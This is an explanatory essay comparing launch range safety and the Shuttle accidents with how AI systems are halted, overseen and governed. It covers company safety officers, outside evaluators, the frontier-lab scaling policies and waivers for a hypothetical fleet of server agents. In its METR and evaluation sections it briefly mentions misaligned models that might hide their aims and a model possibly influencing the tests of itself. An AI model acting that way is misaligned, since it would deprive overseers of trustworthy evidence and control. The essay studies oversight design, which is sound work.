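The flight control officer answers to the range commander, not to the launch company. SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide* places the chief engineer, mission manager and launch director at SpaceX, and the flight control officer and ground safety manager at the range. According to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), the company is responsible for getting a commercial satellite into orbit, while the range has to ensure that a failing flight can end safely. Users paid only $128 million of the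 $731 million that the two ranges cost in 1998, so the ranges did not depend on their customers for most of their funding.

The officer also has separate data. At least two tracking systems must follow the rocket, and they must be separated enough electrically, mechanically and structurally that neither can influence the other. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) adds that at least one source must be independent of the rocket's guidance system, because a faulty guidance system might show the rocket on course when it isn't. A launch company may supply tracking equipment if the range's safety office approves it, but a single fault in any source must not make an abnormal flight look normal.

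The destruct command goes through the range's own system even if the company supplies all the tracking equipment. The command takes precedence over every other command and must stay available throughout powered flight until the rocket reaches orbit or the officer's responsibility ends. Once the rocket's receivers are on and its explosives are connected, the range transmits to the receivers continuously, which helps keep stray signals from taking them over.

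Officers rarely need to destroy a rocket, so they practise on simulators. NASA requires them to show a qualified colleague that they can handle simulated failures, and to serve in a real operation at least once a year for each type of vehicle. An officer who performs badly or has health problems can lose the qualification and must then requalify.

### A duty to follow written rules

The range's safety office writes the rules for a mission, the range commander approves them, and the officer carries them out. The rules cover crossed limits, erratic flight and lost data. Space Systems Command expects the officer to use all the available data and "sound judgment" within those rules.

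The officer can make the rules stricter during a countdown but cannot relax them. For example, the officer may make a piece of optional tracking equipment mandatory and hold the launch if it fails. On a government launch, only the range commander or a delegate can waive a mandatory safety requirement, and the waiver must be recorded in writing. A launch team in a hurry therefore gains little by arguing with the officer. The range also records the officer's communications from ten minutes before launch, so investigators can check what the officer knew and did.

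For commercial launches there is a second outside authority. The FAA can immediately suspend or end a licensed operation that threatens public safety.

An officer with all these powers still needs enough colleagues. Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019) found in *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* that the Virginia launch site had removed one of the five positions at its safety console and given the work to the range safety officer, while it expected launches to rise from about five a year to nearly 20. The officers often have only seconds to decide. Communication seemed to be a problem at every range the team studied, and Vandenberg, on the Western Range, reported trouble during abnormal events despite what it considered robust training.

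### Launch directors, flight directors and crews

The other people who can stop a mission have different employers and aims:

| Role | Works for | What the role can stop | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch director | The launch company or NASA | The countdown | A safe and successful launch |
| Flight director | The organisation flying the mission | The mission, by ordering an abort | The crew and the mission |
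| Crew | The organisation flying the mission | The mission, by starting an escape | Their own survival |
| Range safety officer | The range | The countdown, or the flight itself | The public |

Several people can start a crew escape. Under NASA's *HR-7142*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, ground control must be able to abort the climb to orbit, and the requirement's rationale gives the crew the same power. Ground control and the crew are both likely to have more data than the automatic abort system. Sharing this power makes sense because a late escape can kill the crew, and everyone who can order an escape wants the crew to live.

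Flight termination is different because the crew's interests and the public's may conflict. A launch director or flight director who could veto a destruct command would have to choose between colleagues on board and strangers on the ground. NASA's range standard sets the priority in advance. The flight termination system exists to protect the public, while giving the crew the best possible chance of survival. This may mean delaying the destruct command until the crew has escaped.

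### Autonomous flight termination

Many rockets now carry a computer that decides whether to end the flight. *An Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Bull and Lanzi, 2008) describes an early NASA version, which was intended to save money and remove the delay of human reactions. The range cost of each attempt to launch an Atlas or Delta rocket averaged about $500,000, and the delay can be critical close to the launch site. SpaceX flew an automated safety system on a Falcon 9 in February 2017, and the Air Force expected such systems to cut costs and shorten the time between launches, according to Spaceflight Now's *45th Space Wing*.

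In 2024 the Space Force had approved only one such system. NASA divides its software into three parts:

- The core, called the Core Autonomous Safety Software, is common to different rockets and applies the rules.
- The "wrapper" connects the core to a particular rocket's sensors and other hardware.
- The mission data load is a file with the limits and rules for one flight.

In the early NASA system, satellite navigation receivers and motion sensors supply the rocket's position and velocity. Software checks that each reading is recent and intact, then compares the sensors and rejects any that disagree with the main group. Several processors each predict where the rocket would land and apply the rules. A processor that finds a violation sends an "arm" signal followed by a "fire" signal, and separate circuits count the processors' votes before setting off the charges.

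Range safety and the launch company agree on the rules before the flight. Bull and Lanzi's design puts the rules in a file that people can read, which matters because whoever approves the rules has to be able to check them.

No person decides during flight whether to terminate it, but the range keeps much of its authority. Its safety office reviews the software and hardware and must approve any later change. A government representative watches the system's status until liftoff and can call a hold over a voice link. After the flight, engineers analyse the recorded data to check that the system worked. Ground staff still follow the rocket, but their display can usually lag by up to five seconds because they only need to detect a failure and find the debris. An officer who had to decide whether to terminate the flight would generally need data less than a quarter of a second old.

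A computer can act without the several seconds that a person may need, and it makes the same decision every time it receives the same data. It doesn't tire, and nobody can talk it out of a decision. But it applies a mistake in the file just as reliably, and it can't handle a situation that nobody wrote a rule for. When the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, its two boosters unexpectedly kept flying on their own, and the range safety officer destroyed them. Software written for an intact Shuttle might not have recognised the danger.

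Bull and Lanzi argued that software could replicate officers' decisions. This is plausible for familiar failures, since they took their types of rule from the officers' own practice, but much less certain for new ones. Rockets suit automation because engineers understand their motion well and a few seconds can decide whether debris hits a town. An AI agent can do harm in many more ways, so its operator needs both automatic limits and a person who can stop it for a reason that nobody listed. That person should be able to order a stop but not cancel an automatic one.

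### NASA's technical authority

A range protects the public, but NASA also needed independent people to challenge decisions about its crews. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended a technical authority funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and check independently that a vehicle was ready to launch.

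NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health. To accept a risk to human safety, a programme manager needs the agreement of the relevant authority and the consent of the people who will bear the risk. Disagreements go to more senior officials and can reach NASA's administrator. A programme also needs the technical authority's approval to adapt NASA's range safety standard.

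This arrangement is less independent than range safety, because the technical authority and the programme manager work for the same agency and administrator. But it is useful much earlier, because an engineer with authority over standards can make a rocket's designers fix a bad design. A range safety officer can destroy the rocket but can't require that fix.

### Five tests of independence

These arrangements suggest five questions to ask about anyone who is supposed to be able to stop a system:

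1. **Reporting line:** Does this person answer to someone other than the people who want the system to run?
2. **Own data:** Can they learn what the system is doing without relying on those people?
3. **Own means of stopping:** Can they stop it without asking anyone else to act?
4. **Protection from reprisal:** Will their job, pay or access survive an unpopular stop?
5. **Rules fixed in advance:** Do both sides know beforehand what requires a stop?

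The reporting line matters because it changes which costs people notice. For the server company, costs of $10,000 for a false halt and $190,000 for a missed one gave a break-even probability of 5%. But customers suffer most of the damage. If an operations manager feels the whole cost of a halt but only a tenth of the damage, the calculation becomes:

10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 19,000) ≈ 34%

The manager would then, without any bad intentions, let the fleet run with a one-in-three chance of a real fault. A safety officer can be biased the other way. If the officer feels only a tenth of the loss from a halt but all of the damage from a fault, the break-even probability falls to about 0.5%, and the fleet stops far too often. Rules that both accept in advance limit these biases.

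### Safety officers and boards in AI companies

A safety officer inside an AI company usually has better information than any outsider and can get a model switched off quickly, but the reporting line is the weak point. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving decisions to train and release models. The company appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models well, but a person in both roles has to judge work that they also lead. To avoid this conflict, NASA's investigators asked for an authority with no responsibility for schedules.

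OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. The committee is led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, and belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the committee's powers. Kolter was to sit on the foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. In an interview with the Associated Press that November, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

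The committee has a strong reporting line and strong formal power, but it relies on the company's staff to report problems and carry out its orders. It is suited to release decisions, which take weeks, but is too slow to stop an agent that is already deleting databases.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

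The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. An AI company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. But OpenAI was judging people whose work could produce evidence against its products, a power that a launch company doesn't have over a range safety officer.

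Two changes would help whichever account is correct. OpenAI could write down what its staff may tell an evaluator, and a body outside management could review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect. If OpenAI's reasons were sound, such a review would have taken a little time and made its account easier to believe.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is independent of Anthropic's management but depends on Anthropic for evidence. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

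METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason for confidence will weaken as the models improve. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

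After estimating in November how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had a serious reason for redacting parts of that estimate, but the redactions require readers to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, and they let a company under review decide what to withhold.

The reviews produced criticism that Anthropic's own report did not contain, which is a good sign of independence. But they gave METR no power to stop a model, and they could not serve as an emergency check because METR did not publish its opinion on the July risk until late October.

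### Nineteen days without two models

Governments can force a company to stop. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

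The withdrawal proves that an outside authority can stop a leading AI company's models, but it is much harder to say whether stopping them was right. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published criteria, a company cannot design its models to meet them, and outsiders cannot tell a justified stop from a false abort. A government may also want a model withdrawn for diplomatic, military or political reasons. The launch rules guard against this better because a company knows the limit before liftoff.

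### Powers to stop AI in European law

The EU's AI Act sets out its powers in advance. Its Digital Omnibus amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These include AI systems for certain uses in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in products such as machinery.

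| Power or duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | European Commission | August 2, 2026 |
| Require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk | National authorities | August 2, 2026 |
| Design a high-risk system so that a person can halt it safely, for example with a stop button | The system's provider | December 2, 2027 for listed uses, August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
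| Suspend the use of a high-risk system that may present a risk | The organisation using it | The same two dates |

The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to it, including its source code, so it does not have to rely only on the developer's reports. If a developer ignores its measures, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law also protects people who report breaches of the Act.

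These powers are too slow for an emergency. A national authority sets the deadline for correcting or withdrawing a risky system, and it can normally allow up to 15 working days. The server company tolerates five harmful actions. If its agents were taking 10 an hour, they would take about 5,000 in those three weeks.

### Authority inside the company or outside it

Here is how each authority does on the five tests:

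| | Reporting line | Own data | Own means of stopping | Protection from reprisal | Rules fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Range safety officer** | Separate | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes |
| **Company safety officer** | Inside | Full access to the company's | Usually | Weak | Partly |
| **OpenAI's committee** | Mostly separate | No | By order | Moderate | Partly |
| **METR** | Separate | No | No | Can lose access | No |
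| **US government** | Separate | Some, by agreement | By order | Strong | Not public |
| **European Commission** | Separate | Can demand it | By order | Strong | Mostly |

One argument for keeping authority inside the company is that its engineers can tell a strange but harmless update from a real fault, and they are there to respond quickly. The company also has an interest in safety, since a serious accident drives customers away. Outside authorities may ask for too much because someone else pays. The National Research Council describes how the Western Range made a company retest antennas of a design that had flown for nearly 30 years. The tests cost $300,000, and the range approved the antennas unchanged.

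The case for outside authority is that the people at risk often have no say in the company. A firm that can dismiss its safety staff and edit its evaluator's findings controls the evidence against it. Spaceflight also has a good record with outside authority. By 2000, no launch accident in the US space program had killed or seriously injured a member of the public or a launch site worker. Remote launch sites and luck partly explain this record, but it at least shows that an industry can grow while outsiders control the destruct switch.

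Autonomous flight termination offers a way to combine company operation with outside control. The computer flies on the company's rocket and acts in milliseconds, but the company cannot change its rules alone. An AI company could likewise run its own emergency stops, using limits that an outside body had approved beforehand. The outside body would receive the raw monitoring data, and the company would need its agreement to loosen a limit or restart after a serious incident. The company could still apply stricter limits at any time.

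This works only if the outside body can judge the limits. It can realistically do so for server agents, because people can count the damage they do. But even METR doubts that current methods would reveal the danger in a model that might hide its aims, so outside approval would add less assurance there.

### Who can stop the server agents

The company with 2,000 server agents divides the decisions like this:

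| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Pause all changes after two confirmed alarms | Software, automatically |
| Halt the fleet | The on-call engineer |
| Stop one copy that is behaving strangely | Any engineer |
| Cut the agents off from one customer's servers | That customer |
| Tighten a limit | The head of safety |
| Loosen a limit | The head of safety and an outside auditor, both in writing |
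| Restart after a real fault | The head of safety and the auditor, if neither worked on the fix |

The on-call engineers work for the head of safety, who reports to a committee of outside directors. The head of operations has to make the agents useful and keep customers happy, but has no power over the safety team's pay or jobs. Only the committee can dismiss anyone on that team. An engineer who halts the fleet under the written rules faces no penalty if the alarm turns out to be false, though the company still investigates the cause.

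The safety team runs the program that compares the servers with their earlier state, using accounts that neither the agents nor the operations staff can change. The team also controls the program that renews the agents' access, so if operations staff refused to stop the fleet, the on-call engineer could stop it by letting that access expire, though this would take up to 15 minutes.

Customers also keep their own switches, because the servers and data belong to them. A customer whose shop goes offline shouldn't have to persuade the company that something is wrong before stopping the agents. The switch cancels the agents' access to that customer's servers and works without the company's help. It doesn't protect other customers, so the company treats every use as a possible sign of a problem across the whole fleet.

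Someone has to be on call at all times. Covering the week's 168 hours at 40 hours each takes at least five engineers, and the company hires six to allow for holidays and illness. They take turns running the weekly test of the write pause, so each gets practice about every six weeks. At least once a year, each must also handle an unannounced simulated fault, with invented alarms and a manager on the phone insisting that the fleet keep running.

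## Keeping the criteria from being eroded

A criterion can weaken slowly, through a series of exceptions that each seem reasonable at the time. The Space Shuttle programme lost two crews this way, in 1986 and 2003. Gradual weakening is harder to recognise than open pressure, such as a manager phoning to insist that the fleet keep running.

### Challenger's damaged seals

Each Shuttle booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. The second ring was meant to back up the first. NASA kept flying with these seals even after classing them in December 1982 as "Criticality 1", which meant that they had no backup and that a failure could destroy the vehicle.

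Engineers inspected the boosters after each flight. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53°F, they found that gas had passed the first ring on both boosters and turned the grease behind it "black just like coal". After another flight that year, they found damage to the second ring in a nozzle joint, which meant the first ring had failed. In July 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the next flight, STS-51-F, and all later ones.

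Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, waived the constraint six times in a row. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that three senior officials involved in approving the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but several inches of paperwork from the readiness reviews for that flight did not mention the O-rings.

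In the problem record, which the Commission discussed at a hearing, a reason given for letting STS-51-F fly was that a leak test had confirmed the second ring was in place. The test was relevant to whether that backup ring would work, but it did not explain why the first ring had failed. The record also lists the constraint as closed on December 18, 1985. By then, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, had been trying for about two months to get data on how well the rings sprang back into shape.

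### The night before the launch

The forecast for the planned launch time on January 28, 1986 was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. Boisjoly compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On a conference call the evening before, Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience.

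NASA's managers doubted that temperature was the cause, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. George Hardy, another Marshall manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but also that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation not to launch.

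Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then Jerry Mason, a senior executive, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided that Thiokol would recommend launching. The next morning a booster joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

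Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, the company tried to prove they were not ready and couldn't. Lund said he should have noticed the switch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved the seals would all fail, because five of them didn't.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed data from 23 earlier launches and estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature they used for the Challenger launch. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the chance to about 2%. On these figures, waiting made sense if the delay was less than about a ninth as bad as losing the vehicle and crew. But anyone who required proof that the joints would fail would have launched, because the joints would probably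 hold.

The 13% is uncertain because it extends a trend to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. The trend was visible in data that NASA and Thiokol already had. A teaching note from the University of Waterloo uses the case to warn against judging a trend from part of the data. The discussion before the launch concentrated on flights with damage, which had happened in both cool and warm weather, but the flights without damage had all been in warm weather. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

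### Two explanations for the launch

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. This finding supports the view that managers knew about the danger and went ahead anyway.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar suspicion. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes closely studying the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report to determine whether this was a case of misconduct. She concluded that they had not been violations, because the people involved had acted within NASA's rules.

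Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard as normal. This can happen without anyone hiding anything or acting in bad faith. Engineers find something the design does not allow, such as a scorched ring, study it, and find a reason to think it is tolerable. The next flight succeeds, which seems to confirm their reasoning, and they start comparing new damage with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design.

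The two explanations lead to different predictions and remedies:

| | Normalization of deviance | Managers overriding known danger |
|---|---|---|
| **What the records should show** | Written reasons for each exception, which engineers accepted too | Objections from people who understood the danger, and bad news that never reached senior managers |
| **Effect of replacing the managers** | Small, because their successors inherit the same standards | Large |
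| **Remedies** | Limits that past success cannot loosen, and outsiders who review the whole series of exceptions | Protection for people who object, and an independent authority that can stop a launch |

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident better. Even Boisjoly had accepted the damage up to a point. One of his charts that night included the reasoning for continuing to fly, which he called his "comfort basis" for launches within the range of past experience.

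The night before the launch fits the other account better. The engineers said clearly that this flight was outside that range, and their managers overruled them without new test results. But honest misunderstanding may partly explain why the warning wasn't passed on. After an earlier call that day, one Marshall manager thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while another, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Reinartz decided not to tell the Shuttle programme's managers in Houston.

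Both explanations can be true. After years of accepting damaged rings, managers probably found it easier to dismiss a warning about them. NASA therefore needed both sets of remedies.

### Columbia's foam strikes

NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, and by 2003 different people were running the programme. Yet the loss of Columbia that year followed a similar pattern, involving a different part, as Vaughan's theory would predict.

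Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's large fuel tank. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the vehicle, but foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. As the Shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the crew. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA ordered an analysis, but it was not due until after the next two flights, and Columbia was lost on the second of them.

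About 82 seconds after Columbia's liftoff on January 16, 2003, a piece of foam from the same area of the tank struck its left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry, and all seven astronauts died. To remedy this, the board recommended the independent technical authority.

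Mistry (2026), in *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight*, a NASA publication about the Artemis programme, warns that people can mistake one mission's survival for proof that the next is safe. The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident, but with 95% confidence that record rules out only failure rates above about 12% per flight. Even that limit assumes that every flight was equally risky, and Challenger's final launch was not, because it took place in much colder weather.

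### How to tell erosion from a justified change

Refusing ever to loosen a criterion would also be a mistake, since some, like the early lightning rules, turn out to be over-cautious. Three questions help distinguish a justified change from erosion:

1. Is there new evidence about the danger?
2. Did someone other than the beneficiary make the decision?
3. Did that person record the decision and the reasons before the outcome was known?

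The booster waivers fail on the first two. The new evidence, a failed seal, was a reason for more caution, and Mulloy was responsible for the project that a grounding would have delayed. NASA did record the waivers, but the record did little good because senior managers never saw it.

These questions apply to loosening a criterion. A team should be able to tighten one quickly and on weaker evidence, as a range safety officer can during a countdown. Thiokol's engineers were asking for a stricter limit, so Mulloy's complaint about the timing was a poor reason to refuse.

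### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can revise them, so the same questions apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

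The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It prevents two companies from undercutting each other, since each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But both could still weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of a third company with very weak ones.

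Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change that made testing for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI explained the second change by saying that the risks of AI persuasion do not meet its definition of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was more positive about the revision as a whole. It praised the clearer structure and the attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but complained that the document does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

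The clause does badly on the three questions. A rival's release is evidence about how much danger already exists, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own model any safer. OpenAI's leadership would make the decision, with oversight from the board's safety committee. The promise of a public announcement is useful, but the clause doesn't require it to come before the release.

The framework's 2025 text also says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added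 about 20% to computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and said it needed stronger safeguards.

Costly new monitoring suggests that OpenAI was tightening at least part of its practice. In 2025 it also said that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But a promise to halt "until we have specified safeguards" is weak when the company that wants to continue also decides which safeguards are enough. A separate team assessing the danger would help. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

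In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The burden of proof would fall on the people who want to proceed, as it does under launch rules.

### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

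Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted by PC Gamer) if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a commitment to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and the company had not yet put that security in place.

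In 2025, Anthropic made two smaller changes to its rules shortly before those rules would have applied. In March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

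Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing its safeguards than through theft by an employee. This is plausible, and Anthropic published the change. But it gave no new evidence about insiders, and it benefited from an easier standard just as it needed to meet that standard.

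In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, promises to delay development or release in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
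- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, although that may be when a pause matters most.

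The three texts differ like this:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | No release at the High level, and a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Temporary protection, or else withdrawal of the model; a pause in training if security is not ready | A promised delay in two competitive situations |
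| **If a rival is less careful** | May lower its safeguards but must stay above the rival's | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Makes no promise to pause alone |
| **Who decides** | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves policy changes | The same people, but the board and an outside trust must also approve a decision that relies heavily on rivals' risks |

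Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a RAND report described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

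The policy also says that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That could be true, and it is a better argument than wanting to release a product. But every company in a race can make it, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. The trouble with the tests is also a weak reason to drop a pause. Not knowing whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic treated it that way with Claude Opus 4.

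Critics disagree about how bad the change was. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

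Of the three questions, the rewrite does best on the one about the record, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons before it faced a decision about pausing under the old text. The evidence for the change was mostly about competitors and politics rather than the danger of its models. Anthropic's board made the decision in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body in the table, which could give its views but not block the change.

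Later revisions tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. It also clarified that its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research would not be met just because AI progress was faster than it would have been without AI's help. This clarification could have been a way to avoid crossing the threshold, but in November Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

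US launch companies do not face the same dilemma, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't entitle them to exceed the limits on public risk. For AI, Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. The EU's AI Act already covers part of this. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out its practices for models covered by the Act, but it cannot change the Act itself.

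### Whether AI companies are normalizing deviance

The essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* applies Vaughan's term to Anthropic. Its main evidence is that the company, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested the same model. Anthropic disclosed this in February 2026 and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurements. The essay adds that outside evaluators often get only days with a new model, that releases now come weeks apart, and that Anthropic never defined the safety level above ASL-3, though it had promised to.

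These are good reasons to worry, but they do not establish normalization of deviance, which in Vaughan's sense requires a standard and repeated departures from it. The essay identifies no earlier rule against letting a model debug its own tests, and it describes only one case. The undefined safety level is closer because there was a clear promise. But Anthropic formally withdrew a related commitment in March 2025, so this looks more like changing a standard than getting used to violating it.

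A stronger case would need a history like that of the O-rings, with a written limit, a series of exceptions, and a growing tendency to cite the absence of disaster as a reason for the next exception. Outsiders rarely see such a history. AI companies could make the question much easier to answer by publishing how often they waive their own safety requirements and why.

### Waiver rules for the server agents

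The company with 2,000 server agents allows waivers only for its backup criterion. Each waiver covers one server and requires the customer's consent. This protects individual customers, but nobody yet tracks the total number of waivers.

The total matters because the company's tolerance of five harmful actions depends on working backups. If five harmful actions hit servers at random, the chance that at least one hits a server with a waiver is:

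1 − (1 − share of servers with a waiver)⁵

| Servers with a waiver | Chance that an incident hits at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% |

Each new waiver barely changes the risk, so a manager who considers them one at a time could approve them all. Mistry recommends that assumptions affecting a crew's survival have owners, standards of evidence, triggers for review, conditions for retiring them and a route to more senior people. The company adapts these ideas to its waivers. The figures are illustrative:

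| Part of the waiver | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Reason** | Explains why deleting files is acceptable on this server without a working backup. The fact that nothing has gone wrong so far does not count. |
| **Owner** | One named engineer, who has to get the backup working. The head of safety grants the waiver, so the owner cannot approve it. |
| **Expiry date** | At most 14 days away. After that, the agents automatically lose permission to delete files on the server. |
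| **Count of repeats** | The form shows how many waivers this server has had and how many are in force across all servers. |
| **Automatic review** | Starts at the third request in a row for one server, when more than 1% of servers have waivers, or after any harmful action on a server with a waiver. |

A renewal needs a new written agreement from the customer and a new poll. The company counts every waiver of the criterion, whatever the stated reason, because otherwise someone could describe the same problem differently each time and keep the count below three.

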